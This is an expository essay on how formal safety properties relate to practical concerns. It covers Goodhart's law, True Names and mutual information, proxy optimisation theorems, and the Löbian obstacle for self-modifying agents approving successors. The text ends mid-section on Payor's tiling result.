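# Whether formal safety properties capture practical safety concerns

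## Formal properties and the concerns they stand for

A formal safety property is a condition, stated in mathematics or logic, that a researcher can prove or disprove about a model of a system. AI safety researchers want such properties because they express their concerns in ordinary language, which is too imprecise for proofs. For example, no proof can answer "Will this system stay safe after it rewrites itself?" until "safe" has been defined. The chosen definition may not capture the original concern, so a system can satisfy the property and still be worrying, or violate it while giving little cause for worry.

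In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or a later version of an agent that modifies itself. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements. The main appeal of such proofs is that a computer can check them mechanically. A safety concern is a practical outcome that people want to avoid or secure, and a proxy is any property or measure that stands in for what one cares about.

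### From a worry to a theorem

An agent might dose chlorine at a waterworks and be allowed to replace its own control program whenever it finds a better one. The concern is whether the town's water will stay safe to drink, even after ten replacements.

Suppose somebody makes that precise by requiring that, for every possible history $h$ of sensor readings, the dose $d(h)$ that the program orders is at most 4 milligrams per litre. They then model a program as a function from histories to doses and a replacement as another such function. In this model, the agent adopts a replacement only after finding a proof, in some formal theory, that it never orders more than 4 milligrams per litre. If the first program meets the condition, the theory proves only true statements about doses, and every successor keeps the same rule for adopting replacements, then by induction every program in the chain meets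 the condition. (An agent that tries to prove that it can trust its successor's proofs runs into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a consistent theory of arithmetic can prove about its own reliability.) Finally, an engineer connects the agent to a real pump and tank, and the town wants to conclude that its water is safe.

That conclusion can be wrong in three ways. First, the property may not be sufficient, so a system can have it without meeting the concern. A program that never orders any chlorine satisfies the condition, but the town gets cholera. Second, the property may not be necessary, so a system can meet the concern without it. The agent rejects a program that sends a short burst of 10 milligrams per litre into a big tank, even though the chlorine dilutes to 1 milligram per litre and hurts nobody. Third, a modelling assumption about the real plant may be false. The water is unsafe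 if the pump delivers three times what the program orders, even though the theorem is still true of the functions.

An insufficient property gives false confidence, and an unnecessary one rules out good systems. An unnecessary property also makes negative results hard to interpret, because even if no agent of some type can have the property, such agents might still keep the water safe. Rechecking the proof will never expose a false assumption, because the mathematics is still valid. Fixing one of these problems can also make another worse. The engineers could instead require the concentration at the tap to stay between a minimum and a maximum, which deals with both the cholera and the harmless burst. But to prove anything about the tap, they would need a model of pipes and mixing, which adds more assumptions that might be false.

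### Goodhart's law

An insufficient property matters more under stronger optimisation pressure, the literature's term for how intensely something searches for whatever satisfies the property. An engineer who writes a dosing program under the 4-milligram cap will almost certainly write one that also disinfects, because that is the purpose of a dosing program. A search procedure that looks for the cheapest program to run under the cap will return one that uses no chlorine.

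In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional case, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players who are worse than the correlation led him to hope. In the extremal case, optimisation takes the system outside the range where the correlation held. In the causal case, changing the proxy does not change the goal, because the two were correlated only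 through something else (warming a thermometer does not change the weather). In the adversarial case, another agent with its own aims makes the proxy look good.

Let $M$ be the measure and $V$ the value it stands in for. Even if $M$ and $V$ are positively correlated in a reference population of observed outcomes, the policy with the highest expected $M$ may not have the highest expected $V$, because it can produce outcomes unlike any in that population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains this and adds a qualification that people often omit when they quote Goodhart. The argument does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes the target worse. Whether these things happen depends on the measure, the options and the environment.

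### True Names

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), based an argument for mathematical foundations on Goodhart's law. His 2022 post *Why Agent Foundations?* introduces the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners reward the factory for the number of nails and get tiny, useless ones, so they switch to total weight and get lumps of steel. Wentworth thinks many people draw a basically wrong conclusion from stories like this, namely that everything measurable is an imperfect proxy and Goodhart failures are therefore unavoidable. His counterexample comes from security engineering.

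Engineers building a device that handles secrets worry that an adversary could learn the secrets from radio signals the device gives off. As a proxy for "no leak", they design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. The proxy fails when an adversary later extracts information using fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four quantities, whereas correlation involves products of two.

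A toy version fits in a few lines. Let the secret $X$ be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be $Y = X^2$. Correlation is zero whenever covariance is, and here

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E[XY] - E[X]\,E[Y] = E[X^3] - 0\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.$$

So the device passes the test. But an adversary who receives $Y=0$ knows the secret exactly, and one who receives $Y=1$ has ruled out one of three possibilities.

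Mutual information captures what correlation overlooked. It is the adversary's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the signal, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, with uncertainty (entropy) in bits. Beforehand there are three equally likely values, which makes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. Afterwards there is no uncertainty left in one third of cases and exactly one bit, the sign of $X$, in the other two thirds, for an average of about $0.667$. The difference is

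$$I(X;Y) = \log_2 3 - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

More than half of the secret has leaked through a channel with zero correlation.

Now suppose the engineers achieve zero mutual information instead. Mutual information is zero exactly when the secret and the signal are statistically independent, so that whatever value the adversary receives, the probabilities of the secret are the same as before. No computation on the signal can help, however long the adversary works at it. Wentworth calls such a formulation a True Name: a mathematical definition robust enough that people can apply lots of optimisation pressure to it without its intended meaning breaking down. (He originally wrote "precise" and changed it to "robust" when a reader objected. He also conceded that robustness to optimisation is probably not the True Name of True Names, so the idea does not yet have a definition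 of the kind it describes.)

Zero mutual information is sufficient but not necessary for secrecy over a given channel. Requiring it would rule out public-key cryptography, for example. A public encryption key mathematically determines its private key, so the two share a great deal of information, but people still publish their public keys because nobody has published a practical way to compute the private key from the public one.

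### Approximation and generalisation

Readers of Wentworth's post quickly objected that the mutual information in real devices is never zero. Every physical part disturbs every other part a little, if only through gravity, and there is no chance that the disturbances cancel exactly. On this view, the example leaves the problem unsolved, because zero mutual information is the right target but is unattainable.

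Wentworth's reply was a short bound. Let $v$ be the true value of each option and $p$ the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, on any option whatsoever. Let $a$ be the option that is really best and $b$ the one that maximises the proxy. Then

$$v(b) \;\ge\; p(b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; p(a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v(a) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps hold because $p$ and $v$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the middle step holds because $b$ maximises $p$. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. The loss can be arbitrarily close to this bound. For example, with $\varepsilon = 1$, suppose $a$ has true value 10 and proxy value 9, while $b$ has true value 8.01 and proxy value 9.01. The optimiser picks $b$ and loses 1.99.

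The derivation does not depend on the number of options or the intensity of the search, so if the proxy is close to the truth everywhere, the same limit on damage applies to strong and weak optimisers. A proxy that fails badly must therefore have been far from the truth somewhere. Wentworth observes that in actual Goodhart cases, the proxy was a decent approximation within some region and not even roughly right outside it. For example, a nail's weight tracks its usefulness among the nails that factories ordinarily make, but not among lumps of steel. He therefore treats Goodhart failures as failures of generalisation rather than of approximation. A small error is tolerable, but harm results when the error is small in the cases people looked at and huge in the cases that optimisation finds.

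El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and examine the highest values of $M$. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, they find only a very weak Goodhart effect. For instance, when $G$ and $\xi$ are independent standard normals, the expected goal at a measured score of $m$ is $m/2$, so raising the score still raises the expected goal, at half the rate. No finite $\varepsilon$ bounds a normal error, so Wentworth's condition that the error stay within $\varepsilon$ everywhere is sufficient for safe optimisation but not necessary. If the discrepancy instead has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from enormous errors, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among those scores. Two proxies that look equally good on ordinary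 cases can therefore behave in opposite ways at the highest scores, depending on a tail that ordinary cases hardly sample.

The other line of work doubts that training a machine-learning system will ever achieve closeness everywhere. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) split a trained model's shortfall into three parts: the model class may not contain the ideal function (approximation error), the training data are finite and skewed (estimation error), and the training algorithm stops short of the best available fit (optimisation error). None of these errors is zero in practice, and the developers' objective was already only a proxy for their intent. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance or, without a mathematical characterisation of the gap, tell a harmless gap from one that turns catastrophic. They therefore argue that developers of general-purpose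 AI should accept a principled limit on optimisation.

A nonzero gap proves little by itself, since the $2\varepsilon$ bound allows for nonzero gaps. The errors in their decomposition are averages over the situations a system will meet, and a small average is compatible with a very large error on rare inputs. This is the better point, though they do not put it quite this way. Statistical learning theory of this kind does not deliver the uniform closeness that Wentworth's bound requires. But their further claim that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation is a judgement about unknown gaps, not a theorem.

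*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless designers specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. It also proves that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy beats today's level of performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The same proxy can therefore be useful at one level of capability and ruinous at another, so it is hard to call a proxy good or bad without specifying the agent's capability.

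### The radio again

It is unclear whether the bound rescues the radio example. The objector answered that finite samples cannot even approximate the mutual information, let alone confirm that it is zero. If two people each flip a fair coin three times and both happen to get heads, heads, tails, the mutual information computed from those three pairs of flips is 0.918 bits, the same as for the leaky device above, even though the coins are independent. The objection is too strong as a general claim, because when a signal can take only a few known values, enough samples do give an accurate estimate with high probability. But it has force for a real radio signal, whose structure is unknown.

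Wentworth answered that engineers do not have to measure what they can design. No general method decides whether an arbitrary program will halt, but programmers still write loops that terminate because they pick programs they understand. The objector replied that engineers cannot read a physical device the way they read a program's source code, and only ever have a finite set of observations of it. Another reader argued that engineers neither treat hardware as a black box nor claim to know it perfectly, and that a thick enough lead wall reduces the leak to zero within a stated tolerance, at least so long as the adversary is not too resourceful. This is the working engineer's position, and it seems about right.

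*Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) tests whether programs can secretly pass information to each other through the timing of shared processor hardware. It computes the mutual information $\mathcal{M}$ between what one program sends and what the other observes, and compares it with $\mathcal{M}_0$, a bound on what noise alone could produce. If $\mathcal{M}$ exceeds $\mathcal{M}_0$, a channel definitely exists. Otherwise the result is only "consistent with no channel", so the test cannot prove that a channel is absent.

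The exchange did not address what unit "approximately zero" should be measured in, and mutual information may be the wrong one. At exactly zero the choice of measure makes no difference, since an independent signal reveals nothing by any standard. Above zero, the measures can disagree. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) favours a quantity based on how far a signal can multiply an adversary's chance of guessing the secret, or any function of it, and notes that mutual information can be smaller than this quantity by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, a device might pick a random 128-bit key, broadcast the whole key with probability one in a thousand, and otherwise emit a blank. The mutual information is only 0.128 bits, but the adversary's chance of getting the key rises from one in $2^{128}$ to about one in a thousand. The $2\varepsilon$ bound does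 apply to approximations, but only if $\varepsilon$ is small in the quantity people care about, and a measure that gives a True Name at zero is not necessarily the right one near zero.

A device may also leak information through a channel that nobody modelled. It may vibrate as it computes, or two components that the engineers treated as separate may couple magnetically. Channels that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the secret is one random bit $K$, the device's power draw carries an independent random bit $P$, and the radio signal $R$ is 0 if $K$ and $P$ agree and 1 if they differ. $R$ and $P$ each have zero mutual information with $K$, but someone who records both can work out $K$ every time. An engineer could therefore correctly prove that the radio signal alone reveals nothing about the key, and an attacker could still recover it.

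Defenders of the example mostly accept this. One of them distinguished between overlooking an interaction between parts of the system and overlooking a way to exploit an interaction already in the model. A True Name rules out all the overlooked exploits, including ones nobody has invented yet. For overlooked interactions it only offers guidance, by giving engineers a definite question to ask about every component. Wentworth added that when a conclusion proved from stated assumptions turns out false in the world, some assumption must be false, so engineers learn that they have missed something and can check the list of assumptions to find it. The first defender granted that this doesn't help anyone hoping for a design that withstands unlimited optimisation. In the radio example, then, a True Name seems to fix insufficiency but not false modelling assumptions.

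### Proxies in decision theory

Sven Neth's decision-theoretic argument in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) supports one half of Wentworth's account and raises a problem for the other, though Neth does not discuss True Names. Neth studies a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the state of the world is a list of $n$ features, each with a lowest possible level. True utility depends on all the features, the proxy depends on only some, and limited resources force trade-offs. In any state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, lowering it slightly would free resources for a feature the proxy counts, so the proxy could be higher.

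In Neth's example, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x+y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. A state is feasible if neither feature is negative and $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a true utility of about 4.25. This is worse than starting at $(3,3)$, which is worth 6, but slightly better than starting at $(2,2)$, which is worth 4.

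Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed Compactness as a general condition for when proxies fail. It requires roughly that nobody can keep moving in any direction without either running out of resources or letting utility fall below a given level. Neth shows that this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for proxy failure. Compactness holds in the example just given, yet the world starting at $(2,2)$ gains from proxy optimisation. If an S-shaped function squeezes true utility into a bounded range, Compactness no longer holds, but the optimiser still heads for the same bad corner.

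Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. If this holds, maximising the proxy never reaches the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that any feasible state with that feature at its floor would be worse than today's. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually does worse than leaving things alone. Actual Balance holds for the world at $(3,3)$, which optimisation eventually makes worse, but not for the world at $(2,2)$, which it doesn't.

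All this is consistent with Wentworth's bound, which limits what Neth calls ideal proxy loss to at most $2\varepsilon$. This loss is the best achievable true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum, and in the example it is about 2.40. The gap between true utility and the proxy is $y$, which ranges from 0 to 4.25. Adding 2.12 to the proxy leaves its maximum in the same place and reduces the largest gap to 2.12, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4.25. The bound holds but is not very informative, as one would expect when the proxy ignores half of what matters. Neth's theorem also provides a mechanism for failures of generalisation. Features that rose together in ordinary times stop doing so because the optimiser takes resources away from those the proxy omits.

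Neth poses a dilemma for the hope of finding a True Name for human values: a utility function broad enough to capture what people care about is too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to write down will fail under optimisation. Mutual information does not refute this, because "reveals nothing over this channel" is a narrow concern, with no long list of omitted features for optimisation to sacrifice. The True Names programme can go ahead for concerns of that sort. For human values as a whole, Wentworth's fallback is to define a pointer to the value instead of the value itself. He notes that competitive markets with reputations produce good nails even though nobody ever wrote down what makes a nail good. One reader answered that markets do so only in conditions close to those of the present world, with factory owners who are not too clever. Wentworth accepted these limits and said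 that economists know them, because the theory of efficient markets states its conditions. So far he has only described what an equivalent for human values would have to do.

Neth considers changing the proxy whenever it begins to fail, or stopping altogether when things get worse. The stopping rule seems plausible to Neth but demanding, because somebody has to notice that true utility is falling, even though its most important parts may be impossible to measure and the damage may arrive late. Another option is not to write down a utility function at all, and to require only that an AI system's preferences obey the axioms of rational choice, such as preferring $a$ to $c$ if it prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. Representation theorems show that any agent with this formal property behaves as if it maximised some utility function. But such a system "could still kill everyone", so Neth concludes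 that knowing it has this property should not reassure anyone about its safety.

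## Requiring an agent to prove its successor safe

Obeying the axioms of rational choice is a property of one agent at one time. An agent that can replace itself, like the chlorine controller, must also pass its good properties on to its successor. The chlorine example used induction to show that every program in the chain respects the dose cap, assuming that the formal theory proves only true statements about doses. In a 2013 manuscript for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent could make such an argument itself before handing over control. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents like itself, so the same properties recur in each generation, like the pattern on a tiled floor. The most direct formalisation of this fails because of a theorem that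 the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### The model

The agent $M_1$ has a goal $G$ and reasons in a formal theory $T$ that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It takes an action only if it has found a proof in $T$ that the action achieves $G$. Building a proposed successor $M_2$ is an action, so $M_1$ needs a proof in $T$ that building $M_2$ achieves $G$. The notation $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$".

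$M_1$ can read the source code of $M_2$ and prove that $M_2$ follows the same rule:

$$\text{for every action } b:\quad (M_2 \text{ does } b) \;\rightarrow\; \Box\big((M_2 \text{ does } b) \rightarrow G\big).$$

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adds an assumption the argument needs, that $M_1$ can also prove that $M_2$ will do something once it is running. $M_1$ can then try to reason as follows. $M_2$ will do some action $b$. It will do $b$ only if $T$ proves that doing $b$ achieves $G$. Therefore doing $b$ achieves $G$, and so building $M_2$ achieves $G$. At "therefore", $M_1$ infers that a statement is true because a proof of it exists.

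An example adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff has two memory registers. The agent's goal is to finish with \$20, which it gets if the registers end up holding two whole numbers with sum 8 and product 12. It gets \$0 if it leaves them empty and loses \$1000 if it writes any other pair. $M_1$ could solve $t^2 - 8t + 12 = 0$ itself and write the solutions, 2 and 6. Or it could build $M_2$, which writes a pair only after proving that the pair is correct.

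$M_1$ knows that $M_2$ will not write 3 and 5 unless $T$ proves that $3 \times 5 = 12$. To be sure of not losing \$1000, $M_1$ has to prove that $T$ does not prove $3 \times 5 = 12$. $T$ proves that $3 \times 5 \neq 12$, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved $3 \times 5 = 12$. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including $3 \times 5 = 12$. $M_1$ therefore has to prove, in $T$, that $T$ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory of this kind.

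### Trusting without predicting

$M_1$ could avoid the problem by simulating $M_2$, seeing that it writes 2 and 6, and checking the arithmetic. It would then not need to trust $M_2$'s proofs, but it would have done all of $M_2$'s work. An agent usually wants a successor because the successor can find actions the agent can't find, or can't find in time. Someone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program. Its programmers can't predict every move, but they have good reasons to expect it to win.

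Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that an agent be able to approve a successor based on how the successor chooses, without knowing what it will choose. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what much smarter minds would do. An agent that doesn't know which action $b$ its successor will pick cannot check $b$ in advance, so it has to rely on a general claim that whatever the successor proves is true.

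### Löb's theorem

The general claim is the soundness schema of $T$, the collection of statements $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, one for each sentence $\varphi$. Löb's theorem says how much of the schema $T$ can prove:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. If $T$ proved this implication for every sentence $\varphi$, it would prove every sentence, including false ones.

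Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof and the conditions it needs. There are three facts about provability. If $T$ proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$ (necessitation). $T$ proves that if it proves both $A \rightarrow B$ and $A$, then it proves $B$ (distribution). And $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$, because a computer can check any given proof in finitely many steps, and $T$ can follow the check (positive introspection). The fourth ingredient is a self-referential sentence $\psi$, which amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Gödel's methods produce one for any $\varphi$:

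$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi).$$

Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then $T$ can argue as follows.

1. If $\Box\psi$, then $\Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, by the definition of $\psi$. By distribution, $\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
2. If $\Box\psi$, then also $\Box\Box\psi$, by positive introspection. Together with step 1, this gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
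3. By the supposition, $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Hence $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
4. But $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ is just what $\psi$ says, so $T$ has proved $\psi$. By necessitation it proves $\Box\psi$, and by step 3 it proves $\varphi$.

Taking "$0=1$" for $\varphi$ gives Gödel's theorem as a special case, since the statement $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$ amounts to the consistency of $T$.

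$M_1$'s inference requires $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$ of the form "if $M_2$ does $b$, then $G$". By Löb's theorem, $M_1$ can prove this implication only for actions it can already prove good without $M_2$'s help. This limitation, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even though $M_2$'s proofs are all correct and $M_1$ knows exactly how $M_2$ reasons.

The obstacle also affects simpler kinds of delegation. Weaver imagines a machine that builds an assistant whose only job is to search for proofs and report when it has proved some sentence $A$ that would license an action. When the report arrives, the machine knows that $T$ proves $A$, but it can't conclude $A$, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine may be unable to act on $A$ even when a short argument shows that the proof exists.

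### Ever weaker theories

$M_1$ can approve of $M_2$ if $M_1$ reasons in a stronger theory than $M_2$ does. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the soundness schema for $T_n$. Anyone who believes Peano arithmetic has good reason to believe all of these theories. An agent that reasons in $T_{10}$ can conclude that whatever a successor proves in $T_9$ is true, so it can make the inference that was blocked. The successor can likewise approve one that reasons in $T_8$.

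After ten replacements the chain reaches $T_0$, and the last agent cannot use this argument to approve a successor like itself. Starting from a higher theory only delays this. An agent using $T_\omega$, a theory that contains every $T_n$, has to choose a particular $T_n for its successor, which leaves only finitely many further replacements. Logicians continue such hierarchies far beyond $T_\omega$ by labelling the levels with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite, but every descending sequence of ordinals is also finite.

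So the designers have to fix in advance how much trust the chain of successors can use up. Strangely, each successor may be faster and better informed than its designer but accepts less mathematics. In a talk on open problems, Yudkowsky asked how an AI could, despite Löb's theorem, replace itself with a better one that accepts as much mathematics as the original. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a 2012 post by Benja Fallenstein, addresses a toy version of that question.

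### Sequences that do not weaken

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions that meet this demand. Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that activating the next one is justified, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

Let $C(n)$ be the statement that none of the first $n$ candidate proofs derives a contradiction from ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. Let each theory $T_n$ consist of Peano arithmetic plus the axioms "if $C(n)$, then whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true". Each theory is defined in terms of the next, without end, but the technique that produces self-referential sentences makes this legitimate. If ZF is consistent, then $T_n$ can prove $C(n)$ by checking the first $n$ candidate proofs, and so can conclude that whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true.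 $T_{n+1}$ can conclude the same about $T_{n+2}$, and so on forever.

To see that these theories are consistent, suppose that ZF is inconsistent and that candidate number $k$ is the first proof of a contradiction. Then $C(k)$ is false, so the extra axioms of $T_k$ have no effect, and $T_k$ is just Peano arithmetic, which is true. The extra axioms of $T_{k-1}$, which express trust in $T_k$, are then true as well, and so on down to $T_0$. ZF plus the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" is enough to carry out this argument, so that theory proves that $T_0$ is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the theory is itself consistent if ZF is. If $T_0$ were inconsistent, the theory would also prove that, which would make it inconsistent. Therefore $T_0$ is consistent, provided ZF is.

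This argument is valid, but it establishes consistency using a scenario in which set theory breaks down, and a consistent theory can still prove false statements. If this kind of trust extends through an endless line of successors, the agents can also fall into the procrastination paradox, in which each agent proves that the goal will be reached and leaves the work to the next.

Fallenstein's idea, which goes by the name of parametric polymorphism, gives all the agents the same theory. (The 2012 post introduced it with a faulty proof, which Fallenstein flagged and tried to repair in a later post.) In a simple form, the theory has an extra symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each statement $\varphi(\kappa)$:

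$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and the theory proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

The chlorine controller could use this theory and follow the rule of acting only after proving that the action keeps the water safe for the next $\kappa$ rounds. If $\kappa = 0$, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the controller knows that its successor will act only after proving safety for $\kappa$ rounds, and the axiom lets it conclude that the successor's action keeps the water safe for $\kappa - 1$ rounds. If the round in which it builds the successor is also safe, that makes $\kappa$ safe rounds in total. The controller can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory and rule.

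An outsider can check by induction that the theory is true whatever number $\kappa$ stands for. For $\kappa = 0$, the new axioms are trivially true. If the theory is true for $\kappa = n$, then everything it proves holds for $n$, which makes the new axioms true for $\kappa = n+1$. So the water is safe for a million rounds, or any other number. But the controller itself proves safety only for $\kappa$ rounds, and only someone outside the theory who trusts it can replace $\kappa$ with a million.

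### Changing what counts as permission

Another workaround is to keep the theory but change the rule for acting, so that an agent allowed to act on $A$ is also allowed to act on $\Box A$. Weaver observes that this solves the problems of the proof-searching assistant and the astronomically long proof, but not every problem of the same kind.

Suppose a machine's condition for acting is that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$. The machine may be able to prove that every instance is provable, $\forall n\, \Box A(n)$, without being able to prove $\forall n\, A(n)$. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for a theory that proves the second statement whenever it proves the first. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can have this property. Let $T$ be such a theory, and let $A(n)$ be "$n$ does not encode a proof of $0=1$ in $T$". $T$ proves that every instance of $A(n)$ is provable, because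 if $n$ doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check confirms it, and if $n$ does, $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything. With the desired property, $T$ would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

In another case, the machine proves "$A$, or $T$ proves $A$". Either way $A$ ought to be true, but the machine has proved neither $A$ nor $\Box A$, so it is not permitted to act. Telling the machine to ignore all mentions of provability would not work, because Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves $0=1$", and removing the mentions of provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then $0=1$", which is false.

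Weaver's solution adds a notion of assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in a fixed formal system. Write $\triangle A$ for "$A$ is assertible". The axioms allow the step from $A$ to $\triangle A$, but not the reverse, and let the symbol distribute over "and", "or" and "for all". The logic also doesn't assume that every statement involving assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, a theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the theory proves $\Box A \rightarrow \triangle A$ rather than $\Box A \rightarrow A$.

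The machine then gets a new rule that $\triangle A$ licenses whatever $A$ licenses. This rule gives the right result in all the cases above. If the assistant has proved $A$, then $A$ is assertible, and the machine may act. If every instance $A(n)$ has a proof, then every instance is assertible, so "$A(n)$ for every $n$" is assertible.

The new rule is only as reliable as the underlying theory. Weaver proves that if the base theory's axioms are true, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, and its extension proves its own theorems assertible, just as a true theory's extension does. But it also proves that $0=1$ is assertible. Since everything follows from $0=1$, every sentence is then assertible, and a machine that followed Weaver's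 rule would be permitted to take any action that any sentence licenses. A proof that a theory's own theorems are assertible is therefore poor evidence that the theory is trustworthy.

The rule also does not solve the original problem of delegation, in which $M_1$ must approve, in advance, of any judgement $M_2$ might make. Weaver offers two ways around this. One is to let the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change. The other keeps independent successors and uses new symbols $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \dots$ with the axioms $\kappa_i = \kappa_{i+1} + 1$. The first agent acts if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible to depth $\kappa_1$, meaning $\triangle\triangle\cdots\triangle G$ with $\kappa_1$ triangles. The second needs depth $\kappa_2$, and so on. When $M_1$ reasons that $M_2$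 will have a proof, this adds one triangle to $M_2$'s depth. Since $\kappa_2 + 1 = \kappa_1$, $M_1$ may build $M_2$.

Each successor appears to face a slightly stricter standard than its predecessor, yet the sequence never ends. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever in this way, but the axioms are still consistent. Any finite number of them can be satisfied by ordinary numbers (three agents could use 3, 2 and 1), and a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many axioms. Weaver admits that the system is nonstandard, and doubts that the problem of delegated action as posed has any standard solution.

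### Giving up introspection

Ahrenbach instead argues against one of the conditions of Löb's theorem. Philosophers and game theorists use logics of knowledge and belief to model rational agents. In the usual logic of belief, a rational agent never believes a contradiction, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. The second principle is positive introspection again, applied to belief rather than provability. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs. The agent believes that it doesn't believe a contradiction, so by the theorem it does believe one. Ahrenbach shows that the most common logics of knowledge and belief all "crash" in this way.

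The two replacement logics drop positive introspection but keep the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that it has no contradictory beliefs. In the stronger one, an agent never believes something while also believing that it does not know it. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either logic, and Ahrenbach calls such logics Löb-safe.

Ahrenbach's logics are still vulnerable to a simpler paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. Let $D$ be the sentence "the agent does not know $D$". If the agent knows $D$, then $D$ is true, so the agent does not know $D$. Hence the agent does not know $D$. But this is $D$ itself, so $D$ is a theorem, and by necessitation the agent knows it. The contradiction requires only necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true, both of which Ahrenbach's logics retain. Excluding sentences like $D$ would avoid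 the paradox, but Ahrenbach objects when others do this, arguing that people can reason about such sentences and advanced artificial agents will too. A logic can therefore be "Löb-safe" without meeting the concern behind that property, which was that a self-reflective agent should be able to reason without contradicting itself.

The belief half of these logics is consistent with the corresponding sentence, but it lacks the agent's belief that whatever it believes is true, which the successor problem requires. Adding that principle brings the contradiction back, even without positive introspection. Ahrenbach doesn't model successors, so it is also unclear how an agent would use these logics to approve one. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like $T$ can't give up positive introspection, because $T$ proves it.

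### Proving that proofs will exist

James Payor's approach is the simplest to follow. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) addresses a toy problem from cousin_it's post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor, in which case it gets to see the other program's source code. The program should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but every program in any chain of accepted successors must also accept chocolate.

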